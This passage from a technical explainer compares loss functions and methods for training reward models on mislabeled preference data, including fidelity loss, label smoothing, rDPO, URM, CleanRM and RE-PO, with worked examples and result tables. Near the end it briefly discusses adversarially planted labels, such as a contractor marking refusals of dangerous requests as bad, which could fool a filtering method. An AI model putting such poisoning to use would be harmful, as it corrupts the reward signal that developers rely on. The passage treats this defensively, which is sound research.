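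These are worst cases, and the fidelity loss can do much better. In the version of Long and Servedio's example with accuracy and length, flipping 10% of the labels caused the logistic loss to misorder two of the four pairs. The fidelity loss is lowest with weights of about 220 on accuracy and about 0 on length, which order all four correctly. The obvious pair then has a margin of 220, but a flipped label on it adds only 1 to the loss, compared with 220 under the logistic loss. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches this solution if the steps are small.

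In the example where judges never compare A with B, the fidelity loss is no better than the logistic loss. With many hard labels on a single pair, the fidelity loss fits a gap exactly twice as wide as the logistic loss does. At 10% flips, A therefore scores 4.35 above C and B scores 5.66 above C, so the reward model still ranks B above A. Limiting the effect of each flipped label doesn't help here because the distortion is in the recorded shares, and a fit to many labels reproduces it under either loss.

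### How one bad rating spoils many pairs

The clearest early study of outlier pairs, *Suppressing Outliers in Pairwise Preference Ranking* (Carvalho, Elsas and colleagues, 2008), used a sigmoid loss instead of fidelity loss. It notes that search datasets usually contain ratings of single documents, which developers convert into pairs, so one wrong rating can produce many wrong pairs.

Suppose a query has 10 relevant documents and 90 irrelevant ones, and a rater marks one irrelevant document as relevant. The dataset then has 11 × 89 = 979 pairs. In 89 of them, or 9%, the label favors a document that is no better than the other, although only 1% of the ratings are wrong. One wrong rating can also affect several pairs in preference datasets built from ratings. When UltraFeedback's scoring bug gave the worst of four responses a 10, it could reverse three of the six possible pairs for that prompt.

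Search data also contain outliers that aren't rating errors. A typical query has only two or three words, so the features describing each document may not distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A correctly labeled pair can then look like an outlier to the model.

Carvalho and colleagues first tested whether outliers mattered. They trained RankSVM on a dataset for expanding sets of items, calculated the margin of every training pair, and retrained without the pairs whose margins fell below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from −15 to −4 improved test accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy because it removed too many useful pairs. The best cutoff evidently depends on the dataset and the scale of the scores.

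Their main method keeps every pair. It starts from a ranker trained with an ordinary method and continues training with a sigmoid loss. They tested it on eight datasets, starting from RankSVM and from an averaged perceptron, a simpler linear method that they trained for only five passes. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one.

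| Dataset | Task | Perceptron | Perceptron, then sigmoid | RankSVM | RankSVM, then sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | Search | 0.318 | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.448 |
| TREC-03 | Search | 0.067 | 0.254 | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| TREC-04 | Search | 0.324 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.393 |
| SEAL-1 | Set expansion | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.866 |
| SEAL-2 | Set expansion | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.894 |
| SEAL-3 | Set expansion | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
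| TOCCBCC | Email recipients | 0.425 | 0.479 | 0.472 | 0.480 |
| CCBCC | Email recipients | 0.463 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.521 |

The sigmoid stage significantly improved the perceptron on all eight datasets, though some of that improvement may come from more training after a short start. The comparison with RankSVM is more informative, and it shows only small gains. These were statistically significant on the three set expansion datasets and one of the email datasets, but on none of the search datasets. Apart from TREC-03, no gain was larger than 0.008.

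As with FRank, the researchers used only the errors already in the data, so it is unclear how many outliers were mislabeled. The sigmoid loss could also have helped by reducing the influence of correctly labeled pairs that a linear model can't fit.

The perceptron followed by the sigmoid stage matched or beat RankSVM alone on every dataset, and did about as well as RankSVM followed by the sigmoid stage. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a starting method that is sensitive to outliers may lead to a poor solution. The earlier example with a single weight on length shows how this could happen. Training with the logistic loss gave w = −0.16 because one pair had a large length difference. Continuing from there with the sigmoid loss moves the weight to −0.24 and leaves the same three of the four pairs in the wrong order.

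Someone training a reward model could use the same two stages, starting with the logistic loss and then switching to a bounded one. In the first stage, the correct labels bring most margins above zero, so the bounded loss leaves fewer of the model's own errors uncorrected. But the switch should come before the network has memorized many wrong labels. Once a wrongly labeled pair has a margin of +4, a bounded loss hardly changes that margin, just as it would hardly change the margin of a correctly labeled pair.

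### Fidelity loss in models that judge images

The fidelity loss is now common in image quality assessment, where a model learns to score pictures as people would. Such a model is much like a reward model, and developers often use its scores to compare methods for sharpening or generating images.

*Learning to Blindly Assess Image Quality in the Laboratory and Wild* (2019) and its successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Blind Image Quality Assessment in the Laboratory and Wild* (2020), adopted the fidelity loss for the reasons given in the patent. The 2020 system, UNIQUE, learned from 270,000 pairs of images in six databases. Each database included the mean and spread of people's ratings for each image, so the researchers could calculate a target such as 0.7 for each pair instead of using a hard label.

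That difference matters when applying their results to preference data. With a target of 0.7, the fidelity loss is lowest when the model also predicts 0.7. With 100 separate hard labels, 70 of which favor the first image, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability above 0.7. A wrong target also tends to do less damage if it isn't 0 or 1.

The evidence on whether fidelity loss beats cross-entropy for images is mixed. *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) credits the UNIQUE researchers with demonstrating that it does. But *dipIQ* (2019) reports that fidelity loss made its results worse, and it kept cross-entropy. *dipIQ* used pairs selected for a clear difference in quality and gave less weight to uncertain ones. With few outliers left, a bounded loss may have had little benefit to offset its weaker corrections.

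Wu and colleagues used fidelity as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their model, which processes images and text, writes out its reasoning about an image, then scores it from 1 to 5. It does this six times per image. For each score, they use a normal distribution, as in the probit model, to calculate the probability that the image is better than each of the others in the batch. The reward is the average fidelity between these probabilities and the human ranking. Each comparison can add at most 1 to the sum, so a single wrong human ranking can't dominate the average as it could with a logarithmic reward.

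The model was trained on one dataset and tested on eight others. The average correlation between its image rankings and people's was 0.777 with the fidelity reward and 0.772 with a reward that only records whether the order is right. Fidelity was better on six of the eight datasets. The difference is small, and the experiment doesn't compare fidelity with cross-entropy.

Newer systems still use the fidelity loss, usually with other changes. *Bringing Multimodal Large Language Models to Infrared-Visible Image Fusion Quality Assessment* (2026) scores images that combine infrared and ordinary photographs. It applies the loss to pairs from the same scene and pairs from different scenes, and adds a term that matches each image's distribution of ratings. *MR-IQA* (2026) also compares each image's score with those of all the others in its group, but bases the reward on the margins between scores.

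The closest parallel to mislabeled preferences is training on labels that another model, or the model itself, produced. *Cross-Dataset-Robust Method for Blind Real-World Image Quality Assessment* (2023) used fidelity loss on between 500,000 and a million pairs with such labels, because cross-entropy can penalize hard examples too heavily.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, trained a model to judge Chinese paintings without human labels. The model compared each painting with 10 randomly chosen reference paintings, and they converted the results into scores. They then trained the same model with a fidelity reward that gave more weight to comparisons they were more confident about. Its average correlation with expert rankings rose from 0.504 to 0.709, while training on the majority vote of its own comparisons reached only 0.628. The two methods used different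 labels as well as different weights, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the fidelity reward alone.

These weights depend on evidence about the label itself, whereas a bounded loss reduces a label's influence when the current model's scores contradict it. A developer can also get such evidence by asking several judges about the same pair.

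## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The sigmoid and fidelity losses limit the effect of wrong labels without an estimate of how common they are. A developer who has estimated this flip rate, ε, can build it into the logistic loss through label smoothing, the unbiased correction or the mixture likelihood. These three methods differ greatly in how they handle a label that strongly contradicts the reward model.

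### Formulas and slopes

Write ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the logistic loss at margin z. The corrected losses are:

- Label smoothing: (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).
- Unbiased correction: [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).
- Mixture likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, label smoothing is just the logistic loss plus εz, and the unbiased correction is the logistic loss minus εz/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore adds a constant pull against every label, while the unbiased correction adds a constant push in favor of every label. The slopes are:

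- Label smoothing: −[σ(−z) − ε].
- Unbiased correction: −[σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)].
- Mixture likelihood: −(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

The table gives the strength of the push toward the label at ε = 0.2. A negative number means the loss pushes against the label.

| Margin z | Logistic | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Mixture likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
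| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

In the Canberra example, the misclick at z = −4 gets a push of 0.78 under label smoothing, 1.32 under the unbiased correction and 0.05 under the mixture likelihood.

### Label smoothing adds a second round of flips

Label smoothing, the method behind cDPO, is a standard technique for training classifiers. Its gradient is zero when the score margin z equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is log 4, or about 1.39, at ε = 0.2. Beyond that margin, minimizing the loss moves the two scores closer together.

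The smoothed loss equals the average logistic loss after randomly flipping a share ε of the labels. Smoothing therefore has the same effect as adding uniform flips, even when the labels already contain some. At a true flip rate of 20%, the ordinary logistic loss shrinks a true reward gap of 4 to 1.32, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 shrinks it further to 0.72.

Smoothing can still help when data are limited. When a large network memorizes a wrong label, the reward gap keeps growing under the logistic loss but stops growing at 1.39 under smoothing. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used the smoothed loss to train reward models, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) says this gave better results than ordinary training on noisy data.

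### The unbiased correction

Natarajan and colleagues derived the unbiased correction in 2013 for classifiers whose two classes may have different label error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains that the corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips of a label, equals the original loss on the correct label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the correction to DPO, calling the result robust DPO (rDPO), and showed that the correction also works for reward models.

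Suppose the flip rate ε is 0.2 and a reward model correctly scores one response 4 points higher than the other. The corrected loss is −1.315 if the label is right and 5.351 if it is flipped. The average over both cases is 0.8 × (−1.315) + 0.2 × 5.351 = 0.018, which equals the logistic loss for the correct label.

This holds on average, but individual corrected losses vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.67 in this example, compared with 1.6 for the uncorrected loss on the same flipped labels. This variation increases the amount of data needed. Under Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, for simple policies whose starting point covers the relevant features well, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO does on clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%.

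The loss also has no lower bound, because its push toward a label never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33. If a network memorizes every label, right or wrong, with a margin of 4, its average loss is −1.315. At a margin of 40, it is −13.3. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original can't. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links negative average losses to severe overfitting in related problems, such as learning from positive and unlabeled examples. One remedy there replaces the loss estimate with one that can't go below zero.

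For reward models, a negative average corrected loss is at least a useful warning. The average logistic loss on clean labels can't be negative, so a corrected training loss well below zero means the network is fitting individual labels.

### The mixture likelihood, from robots to language models

The mixture likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, accounting for the chance of a flip. This probability is at least the flip rate ε, so the loss is at most −log ε, or log 5 ≈ 1.61 at ε = 0.2.

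Christiano and colleagues used this loss in 2017, assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. This assumption caps the loss at 3.0 and lowers the gradient's magnitude at z = −4 from 0.98 to 0.24. About 14 correct labels at z = 4 then cancel one wrong label at z = −4, compared with 55 without the correction.

The researchers tested the effect of removing several parts of their method, but not this one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they also don't explain how they chose 10% as the probability of a random answer. That paper instead estimates the probability from the data using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to test the fit.

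Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, had already described the general method, which they called forward correction, for classifiers with any number of classes. It passes the model's predictions for the clean labels through the known error process and compares the result with the recorded labels. Their backward correction instead reverses the error process in the loss, which gives the unbiased correction in the two-class case. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels gives the same model as minimizing the original loss on clean ones.

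Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote down the mixture likelihood but rejected it as biased, because its average over flips doesn't equal the clean loss. It is biased in this sense, but Patrini and colleagues' proof shows that a biased loss can still have the right minimum. The rDPO experiments don't include the mixture likelihood.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues derived the loss again for reward models. They asked what scores the ordinary logistic loss would produce on flipped labels, then rewrote the loss in terms of the scores it would have produced on clean ones. The result is their Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss,

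−log[(eᶻ + a)/(eᶻ + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Adding log(1 + a) gives exactly the mixture likelihood, so the two losses have the same slope everywhere. URM is "unbiased" in the sense that the correct model minimizes its loss, but it isn't the unbiased correction used in rDPO.

### Restoring the true order

In the earlier example with A, B, E and C, where judges never compare A with B, a 10% flip rate made the logistic loss rank B above A.

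Both the unbiased correction and the mixture likelihood solve this. For each pair, the fitted probability is

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

where q is the share of recorded labels favoring the response. For A over C, q is 89.8%, and the formula gives 99.8%, which is a gap of 6. For B over E and for E over C, it turns 80.5% into 88.1%, a gap of 2. A is then 6 above C and B is 4 above C, as they should be. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 still ranks B first, by 2.13 to 1.51.

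However, the correction needs an accurate flip rate. The table shows the fitted scores when the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes a different rate.

| Assumed ε | A above C | B above C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 2.83 | B |
| 0.05 | 2.79 | 3.29 | B |
| 0.08 | 3.62 | 3.68 | B |
| 0.09 | 4.21 | 3.83 | A |
| 0.10 | 6.00 | 4.00 | A |
| 0.15 | infinite | 5.34 | A |
| 0.20 | infinite | infinite | depends on training |

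A ranks first only if the assumed flip rate is above about 8.2%. Above 10.2%, the fitted gap between A and C is infinite, because even a true probability of 100% would produce fewer matching labels than the data contain. Above 19.5%, every gap is infinite. The example is extreme because A and B are never compared directly and A's only comparison is so lopsided, but it shows that underestimating the flip rate can leave the ranking wrong and that overestimating it distorts the sizes of the gaps.

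### Why the mixture likelihood usually works better on finite data

At any margin, the unbiased correction and the mixture likelihood give the same ratio between the gradients of wrong and correct labels. With ε = 0.2, about 3.7 correct labels at z = 4 cancel the gradient of one wrong label at z = −4 under either loss. This ratio equals the odds of a correct label when the true gap is 4, since 78.9% of the recorded labels then favor the better response.

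At both z = 4 and z = −4, the gradient from each label is 26 times as large under the unbiased correction as under the mixture likelihood. These large gradients cancel if many labels on similar pairs contradict one another. If each pair has only one label, a flexible network can fit each label separately and memorize the mistakes. Under the mixture likelihood, the gradient toward memorizing a mistake is much weaker once the network has learned the right order from other pairs.

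Patrini and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. They added known errors to the labels of film reviews and images, then trained networks with cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss, and with each correction. The table gives test accuracy at their highest noise levels. In the review data, 40% of one class and 5% of the other had the wrong label. In the image data, 60% of the labels in each affected class were changed to a similar class.

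| Task | No correction | Unbiased, known rates | Mixture, known rates | Unbiased, estimated rates | Mixture, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simple network | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| MNIST digits | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 32-layer network | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
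| CIFAR-100 photos | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

When the flip rates were known, the mixture likelihood did better than the unbiased correction on four of the five tasks, by a wide margin on the photos. The unbiased correction could even do worse than no correction. With 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, it scored 55.1, compared with 57.9 for no correction and 64.0 for the mixture likelihood. Each photo experiment was a single run, so small differences in those results mean little.

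Patrini and colleagues argue that both corrections are optimal with unlimited data, so the gap between them isn't statistical. They suggest that either numerical problems or the changed shape of the loss makes training harder. The main weakness of both methods was estimating the error rates, although this was easier with two classes, as in preference data.

### rDPO's own results

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on film reviews too, but had a language model write them. They gave GPT-2 large the first 20 tokens of a review, generated four continuations, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped.

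Given the true flip rate, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO, which smooths the labels, reached 0.83. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then optimized the policy against it, the average reward was 0.78 with the logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Smoothing therefore helped with a separate reward model but not with DPO.

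These conditions suit the correction. The true flip rate was known, the same response always won before the flips, and positive sentiment is a simple feature that thousands of pairs share. Reward model training lasted only about 1.6 passes over the data, which left little time for memorization. At ε = 0.4, the rDPO loss also starts five times as steep as DPO's, so some of its faster progress could come from larger steps, depending on the optimizer.

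For a more realistic test, the researchers used Anthropic's HH dataset without adding errors. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. They then measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. cDPO used the ε that had worked best for rDPO, so it might have done better with a different value. In the SymPO comparison described earlier, neither cDPO nor rDPO clearly beat DPO.

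### URM on language reward models

Wang and colleagues compared all three corrections on reward models. They trained each model for three passes over the data, then used it to select the best of 20 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts. They used GPT-5 to compare the selected response with the language model's default response, so a win rate near 50% means the reward model didn't help.

The HH and TL;DR cells in the table give win rates with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. The researchers added no flips to UltraFeedback. "Scaled URM" is the URM loss multiplied by a constant that sets its steepest slope to 1.

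| Dataset and model | Logistic | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | URM | Scaled URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 80.7 / 76.1 / 70.1 | 79.9 / 78.3 / 72.4 | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 82.5 / 81.4 / 74.3 |
| HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 64.2 / 56.0 / 46.2 | 65.7 / 62.5 / 52.1 | 67.6 / 61.8 / 58.2 | 66.9 / 61.6 / 57.9 |
| TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 | 80.8 / 76.5 / 69.9 | 77.3 / 77.7 / 68.6 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 | 83.4 / 81.9 / 76.1 |
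| TL;DR, Qwen-3-1.7B | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 | 80.4 / 76.6 / 66.4 | 76.8 / 73.6 / 64.7 | 81.5 / 80.0 / 71.6 | 82.9 / 79.2 / 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen-3-8B | 54.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 64.9 |

 

URM beat the logistic loss in every case. With Llama on HH, it led by an average of 1.6 points. With 40% of the preferences flipped, it led by about 8 points on TL;DR with either model and by 14 points on HH with Qwen. In that last case, the logistic loss won only 43.9% of comparisons, so using its reward model was worse than using none.

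The unbiased correction gave inconsistent results. On UltraFeedback, it beat the logistic loss by almost 10 points with Qwen but trailed it by 5 with Llama. It did much better in direct preference training, where its average win rate across HH and TL;DR with Llama was 84.7%, compared with 71.4% for DPO and 85.9% for the mixture likelihood.

Two features of the experimental design favor URM. Training for three passes gives a network time to memorize labels, so the logistic baseline might have done better if it had stopped earlier. Wang and colleagues also searched different ranges of ε, trying 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for label smoothing and the unbiased correction, and values of a for URM that correspond to 0.29, 0.375 and 0.44. The baselines were therefore never tested with a small correction, such as 0.05, on data without added flips.

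URM's high settings also change what the experiment tests. As ε approaches one half, the mixture likelihood becomes a rescaled sigmoid loss. At a = 0.8, which Wang and colleagues recommend to practitioners, it takes 1.24 correct labels at z = 4 to cancel one wrong label at z = −4. Under the sigmoid loss, it takes one. Much of URM's advantage may therefore come from its nearly symmetric shape rather than from matching the flip rate.

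### Is it harmless to overestimate the flip rate?

Wang and colleagues prove that URM still has an "unbiased optimal solution" when the assumed flip rate is higher than the true one, and they advise setting the assumed rate high enough to cover the possible noise. The proof assumes that every clean preference is certain, meaning that careful judges would always choose the same response. The correct margin is then infinite, and overestimating the flip rate also leads to an infinite margin.

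Their demonstration has the same limitation. They trained on a single pair in which one response was always better, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. With an assumed flip rate of 40%, URM gave the better response a probability near 100% at both actual flip rates.

If careful judges split 70–30 on a pair, with no label errors, but the loss assumes that ε is 0.2, the fitted probability is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.83, and the ideal gap between the scores grows from 0.85 to 1.61. If the judges split 80–20 or more unevenly, the ideal gap is infinite, so it is the same for a response that 80% of judges prefer as for one that 99% prefer.

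The order on a single pair is still right, because the fitted probability is above one half exactly when the recorded share is. An overestimate can therefore do little harm in best-of-N selection, which Wang and colleagues used for their main tests. They also trained Qwen-3-1.7B by reinforcement learning on HH. With 40% flips, URM won 56.5% of comparisons and the logistic loss won 48.5%. But they used GRPO with only two responses per group. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, and with that rescaling only the order of the two scores matters, so this test provides little evidence about the size of the gaps.

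Overestimating the flip rate is riskier with the unbiased correction than with the mixture likelihood. If all the labels on a pair agree and the assumed rate is 0.2, the unbiased correction's gradient on the reward gap never falls below 0.33 in magnitude, so the gap keeps growing at a steady rate. Under the mixture likelihood, the gradient shrinks as the gap widens, and growth becomes very slow.

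### Choosing ε

The observed labels put an upper limit on a uniform flip rate. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) shows that the flip rate can't exceed the probability of the less common label for any input. If 93% of the labels in some group of pairs favor the response that a reward model ranks higher, a uniform flip rate can't be above 7%. A developer should choose the group on one part of the data and measure the share on another, because the most lopsided group in a sample is partly lopsided by chance.

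Patrini and colleagues turn this limit into an estimate. They train a network without correction and look at the examples it is most confident about. If each of those examples truly belongs to one class, the probability the network gives to the other classes is the error rate. In preference data, a logistic reward model whose held-out accuracy levels off at 92% on its most confident pairs suggests an ε of about 0.08. The estimate is too high if careful judges disagree even on those pairs, or if the model ranks some of them wrongly.

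Another option is to train with several values of ε and compare the mixture likelihood on held-out labels. This requires the full formula, including the log(1 + a) term that URM leaves out. Without that term, the loss falls as a rises even if the scores stay the same, so the comparison would favor the largest value.

Overall agreement between annotators is a poor guide to ε. The agreement figures for HH imply a flip rate of 0.25 or more, yet rDPO worked best at 0.1. For a reward model that will guide reinforcement learning, a developer should start with an estimate of ε from an audit or from agreement on the most obvious pairs, and stay below the upper limit. For best-of-N selection, using a higher ε with the mixture likelihood is a reasonable way to limit memorization. If the errors cluster on certain pairs, no single ε is right for the whole dataset.

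## Handling errors that cluster on certain pairs or are planted

Labeling errors can be pair-dependent, as when annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, or adversarial, meaning that someone plants them on chosen pairs. Both kinds can be rare in the whole dataset and still outnumber the correct labels on the pairs they affect.

### Close pairs can end up with a wrong majority

Suppose response X is accurate, response Y is more fluent, and careful judges prefer X 55% of the time. Annotators reverse 20% of the labels that should favor X but only 5% of those that should favor Y. X then receives

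0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46%

of the labels, so a reward model that fits them ranks Y higher, although only 13% of the labels are wrong. With these error rates, the same thing happens on every pair where careful judges prefer the accurate response between 50% and 60% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap below 0.41. On pairs with a wider gap, the majority stays right.

Changing the shape of the loss can't correct errors that cluster on certain pairs. Suppose mislabeling leaves X preferred in only 46% of the recorded labels for a pair. The labels would look the same if careful judges preferred X 46% of the time and nobody made mistakes. A loss that depends only on the margin has the same average in both cases, so training produces the same reward model. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as an expert's labels, the labels on similar responses or the identity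 of the annotator.

### What symmetric losses still tolerate

Errors can also vary between pairs without favoring either response. If each pair has its own flip rate ε, the average symmetric loss on the recorded labels is

average of (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The last term doesn't depend on the reward model, but each pair's clean loss now has its own weight. A pair with a 30% flip rate has a weight of 0.4, and one with a 2% flip rate has a weight of 0.96.

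Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved that these weights do no harm if the flip rate is below one half on every pair and some available model has a clean loss of zero. A model with zero loss on every pair has the lowest weighted average loss for any positive weights.

Preference data rarely meet the second condition, because even careful judges disagree on many pairs. If judges split 70–30 on a pair, no reward model can bring the average sigmoid loss on that pair below 0.3.

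When the lowest clean loss is above zero, the weights can change which model has the lowest loss. For example, a reward model might only be able to use length. The longer response is better in the 60% of pairs that are casual chat, and the shorter one is better in the 40% that are factual questions. The best rule is to score longer responses higher, and uniform flips wouldn't change that. But if annotators flip 30% of the chat labels and 2% of the factual ones, the chat pairs have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the factual pairs 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38. The model that minimizes the sigmoid loss then scores shorter responses higher, which is wrong on 60% of pairs.

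A larger model could recognize factual questions and order both groups correctly. The extra flexibility therefore helps when flip rates are uneven but all below one half. It doesn't help with X and Y, because most of the labels comparing them are wrong.

### CleanRM estimates error rates for each label

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a small set of clean labels because, they note, error rates for individual labels generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. They train a reward model on labels of single responses, such as likes or dislikes, instead of pairs. For each response x, the error rate μ(x) is the chance that x is labeled bad when it is good, and ν(x) is the chance that it is labeled good when it is bad.

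A small network predicts both rates from the text. The method then uses them to undo the errors on average, replacing a recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

In the example of X and Y, the same formula turns the recorded 46.25% back into (0.4625 − 0.05)/0.75 = 55%.

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport to train the network that predicts the rates. Optimal transport measures how far apart two sets of points are by matching their points so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible. Here one set contains the noisy responses with their recovered labels, and the other contains the clean examples. Two responses are close if their texts are similar and their labels agree. The network adjusts its predicted rates to reduce the total distance, so it learns where the noisy labels differ from clean labels on similar text.

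Finally, the reward model trains on a version of the unbiased correction with separate rates for each response. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss equals the clean loss on average if the rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1 everywhere.

The proof that the method finds the correct rates is less convincing. It averages the recovered label over all the errors an annotator might have made, but the algorithm has only one recorded label per response. With true rates of μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, a single recovered label is either 1.27 or −0.07. These values can't match clean labels of 1 and 0, so the true rates don't necessarily give the lowest loss. The proof also assumes that both good and bad responses exist close to every text, which is doubtful for text that is obviously good or bad.

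For their experiments, Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to good or bad. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. The table shows R² on clean test data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
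|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased correction, one rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Mixture likelihood, rates for each label | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Unbiased correction, rates for each label | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On two of the three datasets, individual rates improved R² more than going from no correction to a single rate did. On HelpSteer, they improved it almost as much. Clean labels alone don't explain the result, because three older methods that also used them (GLC, MLC and FasTEN) reached an R² of only 0.076 to 0.119 on HelpSteer.

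The unbiased correction beat the mixture likelihood here, while Patrini and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Early stopping may have prevented the memorization that usually hurts the unbiased correction. CleanRM wasn't best by every measure. On HelpSteer, its mean absolute error was 0.163, more than twice that of NDX, a method that uses no clean labels.

CleanRM also improved the results of reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B for 20 steps and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It scored 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with the strongest competing method, and 0.665 without correction.

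Real annotators may be harder to model than these simulated ones. A reward model determined the simulated flip rates, so a similar network could learn to predict them, but the mistakes people make when tired may not follow such a pattern.

Pan and colleagues leave training on pairs to future work. The corrected loss extends easily to pairs, with ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) replacing the losses for "good" and "bad", but estimating the rates would require a measure of how similar two pairs are. The clean labels would also be expensive. Labeling 5% of the roughly 170,000 pairs in HH would take 8,500 expert judgments, though on UltraFeedback the gains leveled off at about 60% of the clean set.

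### SelectiveRM drops labels that contradict similar responses

SelectiveRM, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, needs no clean labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes how it matches recorded labels with the reward model's own predictions. A match is good if the two responses have similar text and the recorded label agrees with the prediction. The method has to match only a fraction κ of the data, so it leaves out the labels that match worst, and these have no effect on that training step.

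If a response is labeled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for it and for all similar responses, every possible match is poor, so the method drops the label. Unlike a bounded loss, the method uses the model's predictions for similar responses as well as for the response itself.

On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308. A version that matched all the data by both text and label reached 0.259, and one that matched only part of the data by label alone reached 0.279, so either change alone gave most of the improvement. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table because the simulated errors were different. When Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on CleanRM's version of the data, it reached 0.286, higher than any other method that didn't use clean labels.

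SelectiveRM still needs a rough estimate of the flip rate, because the best κ was about 1 minus that rate. It also started with text representations from an existing reward model, which probably made wrong labels easier to spot.

SelectiveRM's main assumption is that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones. The paper warns that an adversary could violate this assumption with errors that imitate a clean pattern. If a contractor marks nearly every refusal of a dangerous request as bad, the few correct labels on refusals are the inconsistent ones, and SelectiveRM may drop them instead of the wrong labels.

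### RE-PO estimates how reliable each annotator is

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the annotator's record as evidence. They train language models directly, as DPO does, but the same calculation works for a reward model. Each annotator has a reliability η, the chance that a label from that person is correct. The probability that a particular label is correct is then

w = ησ(z)/[ησ(z) + (1 − η)σ(−z)].

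For each batch, the method first calculates w for every label. It then trains the model to assign probability w to the recorded preference and moves each annotator's reliability toward the average w of that person's labels.

For a label with a margin of −4, w is 0.64 and the push toward the label is 0.63 if the annotator's reliability is 99%. If the reliability is 60%, w is 0.03 and the push is 0.01. A reliable annotator can therefore correct a mistaken model. A loss based only on the margin can allow this only if it gives careless annotators the same influence.

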